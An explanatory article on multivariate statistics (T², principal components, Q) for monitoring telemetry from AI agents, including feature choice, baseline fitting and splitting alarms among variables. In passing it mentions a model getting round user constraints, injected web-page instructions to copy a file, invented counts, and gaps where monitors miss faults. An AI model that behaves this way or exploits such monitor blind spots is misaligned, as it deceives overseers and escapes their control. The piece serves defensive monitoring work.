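# Explaining multivariate anomaly alarms in the monitoring of AI agents

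## What a multivariate alarm reports, and what it leaves unexplained

Multivariate anomaly detection monitors several measurements of a system together and raises an alarm when their combination would be improbable in normal operation. Its classical methods come from industrial quality control. *Optimising Kernel-based Multivariate Statistical Process Control* (Duma, Jorry and colleagues, 2025) explains that chemical plants, semiconductor makers and drug manufacturers use these methods because the variables of a process move together, so an operator who reads them one at a time can miss a fault. The methods compress all the measurements into one or two numbers. When one of these numbers crosses its limit, the operator knows that the current combination is unusual, but not which measurement made it so.

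The same methods are now used to monitor AI agents. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps, calling tools (a search engine, a database, a program that runs code) and acting on their results. A session is one run of an agent on one task. During a session, the surrounding software records telemetry: how many tools the agent called, how many tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) it produced, how many errors came back, and how long everything took. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for telemetry, has conventions for AI applications. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) explains that these conventions represent every agent invocation, model call and tool call as a "span", which is one timed step of a trace, and token usage and duration as metrics.

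Developers monitor agents in use because testing beforehand does not catch every failure. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes how the company paused internal access to a model built for long-running tasks after failures that its evaluations had missed. The company restored limited access only with a monitor that checks the whole of each run for signs that the model is getting round a user's constraint. Statistical monitoring of telemetry is cruder but far cheaper. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) reports that scoring one step takes about 200 microseconds, whereas a second language model that judges every step costs more than the agent itself. A statistical monitor also needs no examples of failure, since it learns only from healthy runs. One of the monitors that Dubey tests is the Mahalanobis distance,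 whose square is Hotelling's T-squared (T²), the statistic behind most of the alarms that investigators have to explain.

### Separate limits and broken relations

The simplest monitor sets a separate limit for each variable. It subtracts the variable's normal mean, divides by its standard deviation, and raises an alarm when the result is beyond plus or minus 3. If the variable is normally distributed, a healthy session crosses that limit with probability 0.0027, or about once in 370 sessions. The online textbook chapter *Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* gives the probability that at least one of p independent variables crosses its limit as 1 − (1 − 0.0027)^p. With twenty variables, that is 5.3% of healthy sessions. Wider limits lower this rate.

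Wider limits do not help with the opposite problem, missed anomalies, which can arise when the variables depend on one another. The covariance of two variables is the average product of their deviations from their means. It is positive when the two tend to be high together and low together. Dividing it by both standard deviations gives the correlation, which runs from −1 to 1. Two strongly correlated variables can each stay well inside their own limits even when they stop varying together in the usual way.

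*Chapter 7 Multivariate Control Charts* gives an example with twenty groups of four measurements on two quality characteristics, whose covariances imply a correlation of about 0.92. Separate charts for the two characteristics give no signal, but a joint T² chart flags groups 10 and 20. In those groups, neither characteristic is unusual, but their combination doesn't fit the correlation between them. The same problem arises in monitoring computer hardware, so *Seeing is believing* (2025) uses several detectors, including a standardized score that compares each metric only with its own history and a Mahalanobis distance that takes the metrics jointly.

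Suppose that a monitor records three totals for each session of an agent: tool calls, output tokens and duration. Each total is standardized, so that 0 is the normal mean and 1 is one standard deviation above it. Bigger tasks take more of all three, so the totals rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.8 between every pair. The example treats the means, standard deviations and correlations as known exactly. A session at (1, −1, 1) has somewhat more tool calls than usual, somewhat fewer tokens and a somewhat longer duration. No sensible limit on a single variable would catch it, but healthy sessions hardly ever combine more tool calls and a longer duration with less output.

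### The T-squared statistic

T² measures how far an observation lies from the normal mean, on a scale that the normal covariances set:

$$T^2 = (\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})^{\top}\,\boldsymbol{\Sigma}^{-1}\,(\mathbf{x}-\boldsymbol{\mu})$$

**x** is the column of p measurements from the new session, and **μ** is the column of their means during normal operation. **Σ** is the covariance matrix, a square table with each variable's variance on the diagonal and each pair's covariance elsewhere. **μ** and **Σ** form the baseline. With one variable, the formula gives the square of the standardized value, and with several uncorrelated variables, it gives the sum of those squares. The inverse matrix **Σ**⁻¹ accounts for correlations between variables.

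In the example the covariance matrix is the same as the correlation matrix, with 1 on the diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere. Its inverse has 3.462 on the diagonal and −1.538 elsewhere. Writing z₁, z₂ and z₃ for the standardized calls, tokens and duration, and multiplying out, one gets

$$T^2 = 3.462\,(z_1^2+z_2^2+z_3^2)\;-\;3.077\,(z_1z_2+z_1z_3+z_2z_3)$$

The first bracket grows with any deviation, high or low. The second contains the products of pairs of deviations. A pair with the same sign has a positive product, which lowers T², while a pair with opposite signs raises it. A session with all three variables three standard deviations high, (3, 3, 3), has a T² of only 10.4, even though its squares add up to 27. The session at (1, −1, 1) has a higher T², 13.5, with a sum of squares of only 3.

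The session that will need explaining is (1, 4, 1). It began as a slightly busy session, one standard deviation up on everything, and then the agent wrote three standard deviations' worth of extra tokens. The squares sum to 18 and the products to 9, so T² = 62.3 − 27.7 = 34.6. Uncorrelated variables would have given 18. Nearly half of the value therefore comes from the company the token count keeps: four standard deviations of tokens would be less strange in a session that had also made many tool calls and run long. (A separate limit at 3 would have caught this session too, because the token count is extreme even taken alone. The correlations make the alarm much larger, and they will also make it harder to divide.)

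### Where the limit comes from

The monitor raises an alarm when a statistic exceeds its control limit, which depends on the false-alarm rate the operator accepts. SAS's *Multivariate Control Charts*, part of a statistics package's documentation, assumes that observations have a multivariate normal distribution and chooses the distribution of T² according to what one assumes about the baseline. If the baseline is known, T² follows a chi-square distribution with p degrees of freedom. For three variables and a false-alarm rate of 1%, the limit is then 11.3. T² is about three times the limit for the session at (1, 4, 1), modestly above it for (1, −1, 1), and below it for (3, 3, 3).

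Nobody knows the baseline of a real agent. An operator estimates it from a finite number of healthy sessions, and the errors in the estimate make T² run higher for new sessions even when nothing is wrong. The limit has to rise to match. For new observations JMP's *Statistical Details for Individual Observations* (2025), from the documentation of another statistics package, bases it on the F distribution, and with m baseline sessions the usual form is

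$$\text{limit} = \frac{p\,(m+1)(m-1)}{m\,(m-p)}\;F_{\alpha;\,p,\,m-p}$$

where F with its subscripts is the value that an F-distributed quantity exceeds with probability α. With three variables and α at 1%, a thousand baseline sessions give 11.4, so the chi-square value is then good enough. Fifty give about 13.5 and twenty about 18. Against a baseline of twenty sessions (1, −1, 1) would raise no alarm at all.

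An operator may also chart the sessions that supplied the baseline, for instance to weed out bad ones. Each of those sessions has pulled the mean and the covariance towards itself, which lowers its own T², so the right limit comes from a beta distribution. For twenty sessions and three variables, that limit is about 9, half the limit for a new session.

Shortcuts in setting the limit are common. Duma and colleagues also set a 99% limit at the mean of T² plus three of its standard deviations, as though T² had a bell-shaped distribution. T² has a long right tail, and in the three-variable example this rule would put the limit at 10.3 and raise false alarms in about 1.6% of healthy sessions. *Adaptive Monitoring and Real-World Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems* (Shukla, 2025) applies T² to five agent scores, for capability, robustness, safety, interaction with people and cost. It uses the chi-square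 value with five degrees of freedom as the limit, although the mean and covariance are running estimates. This causes extra alarms until the estimates are based on many observations, and does little harm after that. So when T² only just crosses the limit, the first thing to ask is how the operator set it.

### Principal components and the Q statistic

When there are dozens of variables and many are nearly duplicates, the covariance matrix becomes almost singular. This means that some combinations of the variables hardly vary in normal operation, so the inverse matrix greatly magnifies any change in them. The usual remedy is principal component analysis, which replaces the original variables with uncorrelated weighted sums of them, called principal components. The first component is the weighted sum that varies most, the second varies most among those uncorrelated with the first, and so on.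 An observation's value on a component is called its score.

In the example, the first component is the sum of the three variables, scaled to unit length, and can be thought of as the size of the session. Its variance is 2.6 out of a total of 3, or 87%. The other two components have a variance of 0.2 each and together cover every way in which calls, tokens and duration can get out of proportion.

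SAS's *Relationship of Principal Components to Multivariate Control Charts* shows that nothing is lost so long as one keeps every component. T² equals the sum of the squared scores, each divided by the variance of its component:

$$T^2 = \sum_{a=1}^{p}\frac{t_a^2}{\lambda_a}$$

with t for the score and λ for the variance. For (1, 4, 1) the squared score on the first component is 12, and 12 divided by 2.6 is 4.6. The squared scores on the other two add up to 6, and 6 divided by 0.2 is 30. So 30 of the 34.6 come from directions in which healthy sessions barely move.

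In practice a monitor keeps the first few components, say k of them, and splits the statistic in two. The T² of the model takes the sum over those k components only. The remainder goes into the Q statistic, also called the squared prediction error or SPE. JMP's *Statistical Details for Monitoring Statistics* (2026) defines it through residuals: the model rebuilds the observation from the k scores, and Q is the sum of the squared differences between the observation and its reconstruction,

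$$Q = \sum_{j=1}^{p}\,(x_j-\hat{x}_j)^2$$

With one component, the model in the example can only produce sessions whose three values are equal, so it rebuilds (1, 4, 1) as (2, 2, 2). The residuals are −1, 2 and −1, and Q is 6. Q does not divide by the small variances as the full T² does, so it remains stable when they are close to zero. *LumiMAS* (2025), a framework for monitoring multi-agent systems, applies a related idea using a neural network in place of the components. The network is trained to reproduce features such as execution duration and token count, and a large reproduction error indicates a possible anomaly.

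Duma and colleagues set the limit for Q using a scaled chi-square distribution with the same mean and variance as Q in healthy data. The scale factor is the variance divided by twice the mean, and the degrees of freedom are twice the squared mean divided by the variance. In the example, healthy sessions have a mean Q of 0.4 and a variance of 0.16, so the scale factor is 0.2, there are two degrees of freedom, and the 99% limit is 1.84. The table compares four sessions with all three limits.

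| Session (calls, tokens, duration) | T² on all three components | T² on the first component | Q on the other two |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 10.4 | 10.4 | 0 |
| (1, −1, 1) | 13.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 |
| (1, 4, 1) | 34.6 | 4.6 | 6.0 |
| 99% limit | 11.3 | 6.6 | 1.84 |

Which chart raises the alarm partly explains the anomaly. A high T² on the first component means the session is unusually large or small but has its ordinary proportions, while a high Q means the proportions are wrong. Both (1, −1, 1) and (1, 4, 1) trigger an alarm on Q alone, which is consistent with Duma and colleagues' remark that the SPE (Q) chart is usually the first to signal when a process goes out of control. They recommend using the two charts together, though if each has a 1% false alarm rate, about 2% of healthy sessions will trigger a false alarm.

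The session in the row for (3, 3, 3) has a T² of 10.4 whether the monitor keeps one component or three. The limit is 6.6 with one component and 11.3 with three, so the session raises an alarm only in the one-component model. Anyone explaining an alarm therefore needs to know how many components the monitor kept.

### Three standards for an explanation

The components give some information about the kind of anomaly, but they don't identify a variable. Minitab's documentation page *All statistics and graphs for T² Chart* states that the chart's scale is unrelated to the scale of any variable, and that a signal doesn't reveal which variable or combination of variables caused it. The 34.6 in the example, for instance, isn't measured in tokens or seconds.

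Software can divide the alarm's single number among the variables. Minitab prints a "decomposed" value for each variable when a point is out of control, and Shukla reports the relative contribution of each of the five scores, with capability and robustness accounting for most of the anomaly when an agent drifts from its goal. Readers tend to take such figures as statements about what went wrong. Whether that reading is right depends on what the figures are meant to describe, and there are at least three possibilities.

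An explanation is faithful to the statistic if it describes the calculation correctly. Tool calls and duration do contribute to the alarm at (1, 4, 1), even though both are only slightly raised. If both had been 2 instead of 1, with tokens unchanged, T² would have been 21.5 instead of 34.6, because a token value of 4 would have fit the other two values better. An explanation that gives them some share of the alarm can therefore be faithful, and anyone can check it using the baseline and the session's three values.

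An explanation is faithful to the departure if it names the variable that left its normal behaviour. In the example, that is only the token count, because the session was an ordinary one at (1, 1, 1) before three standard deviations of extra tokens were added. An explanation that includes tool calls is not faithful to the departure, even if it describes the calculation exactly.

Different faults can produce the same three numbers. Suppose instead that the session was very large, at (4, 4, 4), and that a restart halfway through wiped the counters for calls and time, lowering each by three standard deviations. The record again reads (1, 4, 1) and T² is again 34.6, but this time the two variables that departed are the ones that look normal. The first explanation is more plausible because it needs one departure rather than two, and its starting point has a T² of 1.2, whereas (4, 4, 4) already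 has a T² of 18.5 and would be rare among healthy sessions. But this is a judgement about what the session would have looked like without the fault, and rearranging the T² formula cannot supply it. Experimenters know the answer in a simulation because they put the fault in, but in deployment someone has to make an assumption, for instance that few variables depart at once.

Even a correct answer to that question leaves the cause open. An explanation is faithful to the cause if it names what made the variable depart. The agent may have started restating its plan at every step. The user may have asked for a long report, in which case nothing is wrong. A developer may have switched to a wordier model, or a web page may have carried hidden instructions to copy out a file. Each of these could produce (1, 4, 1), and they call for quite different responses. Finding the cause is hard even after a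 run has ended and with more data than three totals. Dubey cites earlier work on agent failures in which after-the-fact attribution identified the responsible agent 53.5% of the time and the responsible step 14.2% of the time.

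## Choosing agent telemetry and fitting the baseline

An explanation of an alarm can only include features that the monitor uses. In the running example, the three features were given and the baseline was assumed to be known. Anyone setting up a monitor for a real agent has to choose features from what the software records, decide whether to compare steps or whole sessions, and estimate the baseline from past runs. These choices matter a great deal for agents because many of their measurements overlap, and when features overlap heavily, T² can raise alarms that are hard to attribute to any one of them.

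### What the software records

OpenTelemetry's *Inside the LLM Call* gives a typical reason for recording telemetry, in which an agent takes 45 seconds to answer a simple question and the delay could come from the model, a slow tool or a loop of retries. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* lists the fields that software should record for each invocation of an agent. They include the agent's version, the model requested, the model that answered, the token counts, the type of error if the invocation failed, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. The span's start and end times give the duration. No field holds the number of tool calls, so a monitor has to count the separate spans that tools produce. The text of prompts and answers is opt-in because it is likely to contain personal data.

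The standard metrics for token usage and duration are histograms, according to the software vendor OpenObserve. A histogram counts how many operations fell into each range, which is enough to chart response times but doesn't show which duration goes with which token count. Calculating their covariance requires both values from the same session, so a T² monitor has to use spans.

| What the software records | Feature for a monitor | Overlap with other features |
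|---|---|---|
| Start and end of the span | Duration | Rises with the number of steps |
| Input tokens | Total input | Includes cached tokens, and counts the conversation again at each model call |
| Tokens read from a cache | Cached input | Already part of total input |
| Output tokens | Total output | Includes reasoning tokens |
| Reasoning tokens | Reasoning output | Already part of total output |
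| Tool spans | Number of tool calls | Rises with the number of steps |
| Error type | Number of failed operations | Retries add calls, tokens and time |

These fields are not yet settled. The database vendor Greptime (2026) reports that the conventions still had "Development" status in May 2026, and that version 1.40 added fields for cached tokens and version 1.41 a field for reasoning tokens. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* now redirects readers to a separate repository for all of them. TrueFoundry, another vendor, describes the schema there as unreleased and warns that two teams can both produce valid OpenTelemetry data but define a model call differently. Token totals are likely to vary in the same way. OpenTelemetry asks for a total that includes cached tokens, but asks software only to make a best effort, either by using the model provider's total or by adding up the parts. An upgrade to the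 recording software can therefore change a token total even when the agent's behavior has not changed. Storing the software's version with each session lets an investigator rule this out quickly.

### Steps or sessions

A monitor that checks each step separately can raise an alarm while the agent is still running and show where in the run it occurred. But checking every step also creates many chances for a false alarm. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per step, a healthy run of 20 steps has an 18% chance of at least one false alarm, if the steps are independent. Dubey, whose monitors score every step, takes the highest score from each healthy run and sets the alarm limit using those maxima, so that the accepted false-alarm rate applies to runs rather than steps.

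Steps also differ by position in the run. An agent's tenth model call normally has a much longer input than its first, so a single baseline for input tokens would make late steps look abnormal. The number of tokens added since the previous call is a better feature because it does not grow with position in the same way.

Session totals avoid both problems because each run needs only one comparison, and a total over many steps has a smoother distribution than a single step. But the alarm comes after the agent has finished, and three bad steps out of fifty may hardly change the total. Features also overlap most in session totals.

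### Why the features move together

The totals are correlated mainly because they all increase with the number of steps, as in the running example. If the number of steps explains 80% of the variance of each total and the remaining variation is uncorrelated between totals, every pair of totals has a correlation of 0.8, the value assumed in that example.

Some totals contain others by definition. OpenTelemetry counts cached tokens within input tokens and reasoning tokens within output tokens. If a monitor uses total input, cached input and uncached input, one of the three is always the sum of the other two. The covariance matrix then has no inverse, and T² does not exist. (Rounding errors may still let the software produce an "inverse" with enormous entries, which is worse than an error message.)

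Context that the model reads again at each step ties the number of steps to the input tokens very tightly. A language model has no memory between calls, so most agents send the conversation so far with every call. Let the instructions take s tokens, and let each step add c tokens to the conversation. Over n model calls the total input is

$$\text{total input} = n\,s + c\,\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

With 2,000 tokens of instructions and 500 added per step, ten calls use 42,500 input tokens in total and twenty use 135,000, so doubling the number of calls more than triples the input. Over a limited range of lengths, though, the relationship is nearly linear. If sessions are spread evenly between 5 and 15 calls, the correlation between calls and total input is 0.995. Variation in step size would lower the correlation in practice, but the two features remain near-duplicates unless step sizes vary a lot.

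Retries link the error count to the other totals. When a tool fails and the agent tries again, the session gains an error, a tool call, usually another model call, and some time. In the ten-call session above, one extra step adds 7,000 input tokens. This link appears only in sessions with errors, so if the baseline contains only error-free sessions, the error count has zero variance and the covariance matrix again can't be inverted. A baseline with a few errors avoids that problem but gives a poor estimate of how a retry normally affects the other totals, so an ordinary retry may look like a broken relation.

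### What near-duplicates do to T-squared

For two standardized features with correlation ρ, the T² formula becomes

$$T^2=\frac{z_1^2-2\rho z_1z_2+z_2^2}{1-\rho^2}$$

If two features have a correlation of ρ = 0.99, a session half a standard deviation above the mean on the first and exactly at the mean on the second has a T² of 0.25 / 0.0199, or 12.6. This exceeds the 99% limit for two features, 9.2, so the session raises an alarm. A session three standard deviations above the mean on both features has a T² of only 9.0 and raises no alarm.

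The arithmetic is correct. The difference between the two features has a variance of 2 − 2 × 0.99 = 0.02 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so a gap of 0.5 is about three and a half standard deviations. If the correlation really is 0.99, healthy sessions reach a T² this high about once in 500. But the alarm shows only that there is a gap, not which feature is responsible. The first feature may be slightly too high, or the second may be slightly too low for a session that was a little busier than average. A session at (0, −0.5) has exactly the same T². An investigator would have to choose between these two explanations, although nobody would notice either deviation on a chart of a single feature.

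The result also depends on the correlation, which the operator can't estimate well enough. With a correlation of 0.98 the same session has a T² of 6.3, and with 0.995 it has 25. If fifty healthy sessions show a correlation of 0.99, a 95% confidence interval for the true value runs from about 0.982 to 0.994, which corresponds to a T² anywhere between 7 and 22. Whether the session raises an alarm can therefore depend on which healthy sessions happen to be in the baseline. Adding features makes this worse, because each one brings new combinations of features that may hardly vary in the baseline.

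### Repairing the features and the covariance

The simplest fix is to drop one of the two features or average them. If the monitor already includes the number of model calls, total input tokens add little. But dropping a feature means missing any fault that shows up only as a mismatch between the two, such as an agent pasting a huge file into its context without making extra calls. If such faults matter, replacing total input tokens with input tokens per call is better than just dropping them.

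A reversible linear change of variables doesn't change T², so a monitor that uses the first feature and the difference between the two still gives 12.6 for the session at (0.5, 0). But it can make the alarm easier to explain. "The gap between calls and input was unusual" is easier to act on than a separate share of T² for each of two features that nearly always agree. Replacing features with ratios can change T², because division is not linear. Ratios remove much of the effect of session length, but a miscounted number of steps distorts every ratio that uses it, and ratios from very short sessions are erratic.

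Counts and durations usually have a long right tail, which raises false alarms even when the correlations are modest. Suppose that the logarithm of a session's duration is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.8, so that about two thirds of sessions last between 0.45 and 2.2 times the median. A limit at the mean plus three standard deviations of the raw duration would flag 1.9% of healthy sessions. Applied to the logarithm, the same rule would flag 0.13%. Logarithms also suit a covariance because they turn products into sums. For example, total output is the number of steps times the output per step, so its logarithm is the sum of theirs. Including all three logarithms would therefore recreate the exact dependence that the monitor was meant to avoid. Logarithms don't help with error counts, because most sessions have no errors. Such a count is better kept out of T² and given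 its own limit.

An operator who wants to keep overlapping features can shrink the covariance estimate:

$$\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_{\delta}=(1-\delta)\,\mathbf{S}+\delta\,\mathbf{D}$$

Here **S** is the covariance matrix from the baseline sessions, **D** is the same matrix with everything off the diagonal set to zero, and δ is a number between 0 and 1. The variances stay the same and every correlation falls by the same proportion. With δ = 0.05, a correlation of 0.99 becomes 0.94, and the T² for (0.5, 0) falls from 12.6 to 2.2. The T² for (3, 3) rises only from 9.0 to 9.3.

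Shrinkage also invalidates the chi-square limit. If the true correlation is 0.99, the limit that gives 1% false alarms with the shrunken matrix is about 7 instead of 9.2, so an operator should set the limit from healthy sessions that were not used to fit the baseline. The large session at (3, 3) now raises an alarm and the small gap does not, the reverse of the result without shrinkage. Choosing δ is therefore partly a decision about which departures deserve attention. Shukla makes shrinkage the default and reports that it improved robustness with small samples. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (Zhao, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to score models on groups of nearly collinear features, adding 0.1 to each diagonal entry of the correlation matrix before inverting it. In the two-feature example, that would reduce T² from 12.6 to 1.2.

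### How much normal behaviour varies by task

These repairs don't help if the baseline mixes sessions that shouldn't be compared. Suppose an agent does equal numbers of short and long tasks. Within each type, tool calls and tokens are uncorrelated and each has a standard deviation of 1, but long tasks average four units more of both. Pooling the sessions produces a correlation of 0.8, entirely because the two types have different averages. Suppose the agent then makes as many calls in a short task as it does in an average long one, but uses the average number of tokens for a short task. T² is 8.0 against the pooled baseline, which is below the limit of 9.2, and calls and tokens appear equally unusual. If the baseline contains only short tasks, T² rises to 16 and only the number of calls is unusual.

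Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, measured how much agents' behavior varies when the task stays the same. He ran six models on 19 tasks, ten times each, for 1,140 runs in total. The tools were simulated and always returned the same output for the same input, so any variation came from the models. To compare two runs, he took the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one sequence of tool names into the other, and divided it by the length of the longer sequence. He subtracted the result from one and averaged over pairs of runs to get a similarity between 0 and 1. To compare the arguments passed to the tools, he measured the share of name-and-value pairs that two runs had in common at each step.

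On average, the tool sequences had a similarity of 0.87 and the arguments 0.69, while the final answers matched word for word in fewer than 5% of comparisons. Across task categories, sequence similarity ranged from 0.79 for deliberately ambiguous requests to 0.91 for scheduling, and argument similarity ranged from 0.52 to 0.77. Features built from tool names should therefore have narrower baselines than features built from text. They also seem more informative. When Yagubyan split the results at a sequence similarity of 0.90, the more consistent half was correct 90.2% of the time and the rest 61.2%, whereas variation in arguments had no significant relation to correctness.

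The same experiment shows why tasks may need their own variances as well as their own means. Easy tasks took 1.9 tool calls on average with a standard deviation of 0.7, and hard tasks took 3.0 with a standard deviation of 2.4. A session with five calls is therefore 4.4 standard deviations above the mean for an easy task, but only 0.8 above it for a hard one. A normal distribution can also fit counts badly. With the hard-task mean and standard deviation, it would put about 11% of sessions below zero calls. Yagubyan's tasks were short and his models date from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figures won't carry over to agents that now work for hours. It is still worth checking one's own data for a large difference in spread between easy and hard tasks.

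Zhao and colleagues studied a far larger and messier collection of 345,667 published agent runs. They sampled 27,803 of them, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses (the software that runs a model in a loop and connects it to tools). They extracted 318 features of what agents did and how they wrote, such as how often planning followed an evaluation. Many of these are harder to obtain than telemetry because a second language model had to label every step. For each model on each task, they randomly split the runs in half and checked whether the two halves' averages agreed across the collection. Only 179 features passed, of which 118 also ranked the models in a reasonably similar order on different tasks. Of those 118, 79 also differed enough between models.

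Even the surviving features vary a lot from run to run. The last test required only that differences between models make up 10% of a feature's remaining variance, so up to 90% could lie between runs of the same model. Sixty-one features were stable within a task but not across tasks, so a model that scored high on one kind of task could well score low on another. A baseline fitted on one task can therefore be wrong for another, and the error can differ by model.

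One option is to fit a separate baseline for each type of task, which allows the means, variances and correlations all to differ but leaves fewer sessions for each baseline. In the running example, the limit rose from about 11 to 18 when the baseline shrank from a thousand sessions to twenty. The other option is to estimate an average offset for each task, subtract it, and pool what remains. Zhao and colleagues do this for tasks and harnesses with a regression that also includes the model, so that the offset for a harness used mostly by one model doesn't include that model's effect. Subtracting offsets needs less data but corrects only the means, so it would not remove the difference in spread between Yagubyan's easy and hard tasks.

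The operator should assign the task type from the request, before the run starts. If the monitor infers it from the agent's behaviour, an agent that abandons a short task and begins a much larger one may be compared with the wrong baseline and raise no alarm.

### Shukla's five axis scores

Two recent preprints, each by a single author, put Mahalanobis alarms to work on agents, and they handle overlapping features quite differently. Shukla starts with about 15 metrics, standardizes each against a rolling window, and combines them into the five scores that enter T². Separate limits on each score, based on a moving average, run alongside the joint alarm. (A baseline that moves with the data raises difficulties of its own, which belong with the problem of changing agents.)

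In simulated workflows where agents drifted from their goal, this system raised an alarm after 5.6 seconds on average, compared with 12.3 seconds for fixed limits on single metrics. Its false-positive rate was 0.9%, against 4.5% for the fixed limits, 2.8% for the moving averages alone and 3.1% for the joint distance alone. But the algorithm raises an alarm if either of its two tests does, so with the same limits it cannot have fewer false positives than either test alone. The settings must have differed between the versions compared, which makes it hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from combining the tests.

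Combining metrics into scores removes much redundancy but limits how specific an explanation can be. For instance, the capability score combines latency, throughput and cost, so an alarm that points to capability doesn't show which of these changed. Opposite changes in two of them can also cancel before T² is calculated. Shukla describes an attribution plot in words but says it is "not shown due to space". Without the values, readers can't check the shares reported for goal drift or see how much they varied between runs.

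### Dubey's three channels

Dubey keeps far more features, 43 per step in the basic version, in three channels. The first holds 32 numbers that summarize the step's text, computed from its three-character fragments. The second holds four measures of how improbable the model's tokens were. The third describes the action by its type, the logarithm of its latency, the length of its output and whether it failed. For each channel, the main monitor uses a small recurrent network to predict the next step from the steps so far. It turns the prediction error into a surprise score and adds up the excess over time, so a small but persistent shift eventually crosses the limit.

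The alarm then takes the channel with the highest accumulated score. Dubey uses the maximum because averaging would dilute the signal. If the four token measures each had ten times their usual surprise and the other 39 features were normal, the average over all 43 would not even double. Taking the maximum mattered more than the choice of network: another kind of recurrent network overtook Dubey's own once it had the same arrangement. It also gives an investigator a coarse explanation with no further analysis, since the monitor has already identified which channel raised the alarm. That explanation is faithful to the statistic by construction, but it may not be faithful to the departure, because a looping agent may produce repetitive text, unusually predictable tokens and odd timings all at once.

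The tests cover 2,823 episodes (Dubey's word for sessions) in 25 datasets, with three small open models, one commercial model and three agent frameworks. Dubey writes in the introduction that 770 episodes used real tools, but in a later section that all of them did. In most of the failures, Dubey injected a known fault partway through the run. Detection depended strongly on the type of fault.

| Injected fault | Share detected, across datasets from real agents |
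|---|---|
| Looping | 0.48 to 1.00 |
| Cascade of tool errors | 0.17 to 1.00, and at least 0.55 in seven of nine |
| Goal drift | 0.66 to 0.86 in four of five |
| Malformed data in a tool result | 0.05 to 0.50 |
| Wrong document retrieved | 0.00 to 0.20 |

The monitor detects faults that change what the agent does but mostly misses faults that change only the content it works with. Adding a fourth channel, with nine features that check whether tool results are relevant and well-formed, raised detection of content faults from 0.28 to 0.59. This channel needs the text of the tool results, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default. The token measures contributed nothing in the four datasets where Dubey removed them. Choosing features by how easy they are to record would therefore be a mistake. An alarm system without content features also cannot identify content as the source of a problem.

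The recurrent monitor's advantage over a plain Mahalanobis distance also grew with the number of steps after the fault. It detected 9 percentage points more failures when the run ended within three steps of the fault, and 40 points more when the run continued for nine or more. A Mahalanobis distance applied to the changes between steps did better overall on the datasets with short episodes. For an agent that usually finishes in a few steps, the statistic that is easier to explain may therefore sacrifice little or no detection performance.

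Faults that arose without injection were harder to detect. Among 30 runs at a high temperature, 11 failed: seven stopped without an answer, three reported invented counts, and one mixed in unsupported material. The behavioural monitors caught one of the three runs with invented counts. A five-line check for an empty or unfinished last step caught all seven that stopped without an answer. A larger comparison tested fixed rules and the monitor on the same episodes. The rules, which recomputed the agent's totals from its tool results, caught 60% of failures with no false positives among 63 healthy runs. The monitor caught 54% with 11 false positives. When a rule raises an alarm, the operator knows which check failed, so the alarm needs no separate explanation. The same information helped the agent recover. When Dubey rolled back failed runs and told the agent which check it had failed, 45% recovered,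 compared with 16% after a rollback without that information.

A baseline fitted to one model can fail on another. Dubey calibrated the main monitor on runs of one open model, Qwen2.5 7B, and applied it to another, Llama 3.1 8B, with the same tasks, tools and plan of injected faults. The monitor's AUROC, the probability that a failed run scores higher than a healthy one, was 0.527, barely better than chance, and it raised false alarms in 75% of healthy runs. Recalibrating on healthy Llama runs raised the AUROC to 0.885. The features and algorithm hadn't changed, so the fault lay in the baseline. Any explanation of those false alarms, however carefully the method divided the score among the features, would have described differences between the two models.

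Temperature can matter too. At high temperature, even a baseline from the same temperature produced false alarms in 36% of healthy runs. Dubey concludes that the baseline has to come from the exact conditions of use, including temperature, tools and typical latency. OpenTelemetry defines fields for the model that answered, the agent's version and the temperature of each invocation, though the list of tools is opt-in. An investigator can compare these fields with those of the baseline sessions in seconds. If one has changed, they have a candidate explanation before dividing T².

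## Splitting a T-squared alarm among the variables

If the model, the agent's version and its settings all match the baseline, an investigator can then ask which variables account for a session's T². The formula attributes only part of T² to individual variables. For the session at (1, 4, 1), the squared deviations add 3.5 for tool calls, 55.4 for tokens and 3.5 for duration. The products of pairs subtract 12.3 for calls with tokens, 12.3 for tokens with duration and 3.1 for calls with duration, which leaves 34.6. Each product involves two variables, and the formula doesn't specify how to divide it between them. Statisticians have proposed several rules for this, which give very different answers on strongly correlated telemetry.

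### Adding the variables one at a time

The Mason-Young-Tracy decomposition brings in the variables one at a time and attributes to each the amount it adds to T². Mason, Young and Tracy published it in 1995. *Multivariate Statistical Process Control Charts and the Problem of Interpretation* (Bersimis, Panaretos and Psarakis, 2009) describes it as the most valued method of interpreting an alarm.

Lee (2018), in *Identification of the out-of-control variable based on Hotelling's T2 statistic*, works through the derivation. Set one variable aside, say the last, and predict it from the others by linear regression. The baseline supplies everything the regression needs. Let **c** hold the covariances of the last variable with the others, and let the subscript R mark the means, deviations and covariance matrix of those others. The prediction, and the variance of healthy sessions around it, are

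$$\hat{x}_p=\mu_p+\mathbf{c}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_R^{-1}(\mathbf{x}_R-\boldsymbol{\mu}_R),\qquad s_p^2=\sigma_p^2-\mathbf{c}^{\top}\boldsymbol{\Sigma}_R^{-1}\mathbf{c}$$

T² then separates into two pieces:

$$T^2=T^2_R+\frac{(x_p-\hat{x}_p)^2}{s_p^2}$$

The first term is the T² computed without the last variable. The fraction is a conditional term, the squared and scaled distance between the last variable and the value the others predict for it. The split works because T² appears in the exponent of the normal density. The density of a whole session is the density of the other variables times the density of the last one given the others, and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

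The piece that remains is an ordinary T², so the same step applies to it again, until only one variable is left and there is nothing to predict it from. With three variables this gives

$$T^2=T^2_{1}+T^2_{2\cdot 1}+T^2_{3\cdot 1,2}$$

where the numbers after the dot are the variables that do the predicting. The first term is unconditional. It is simply the square of the variable's standardized value.

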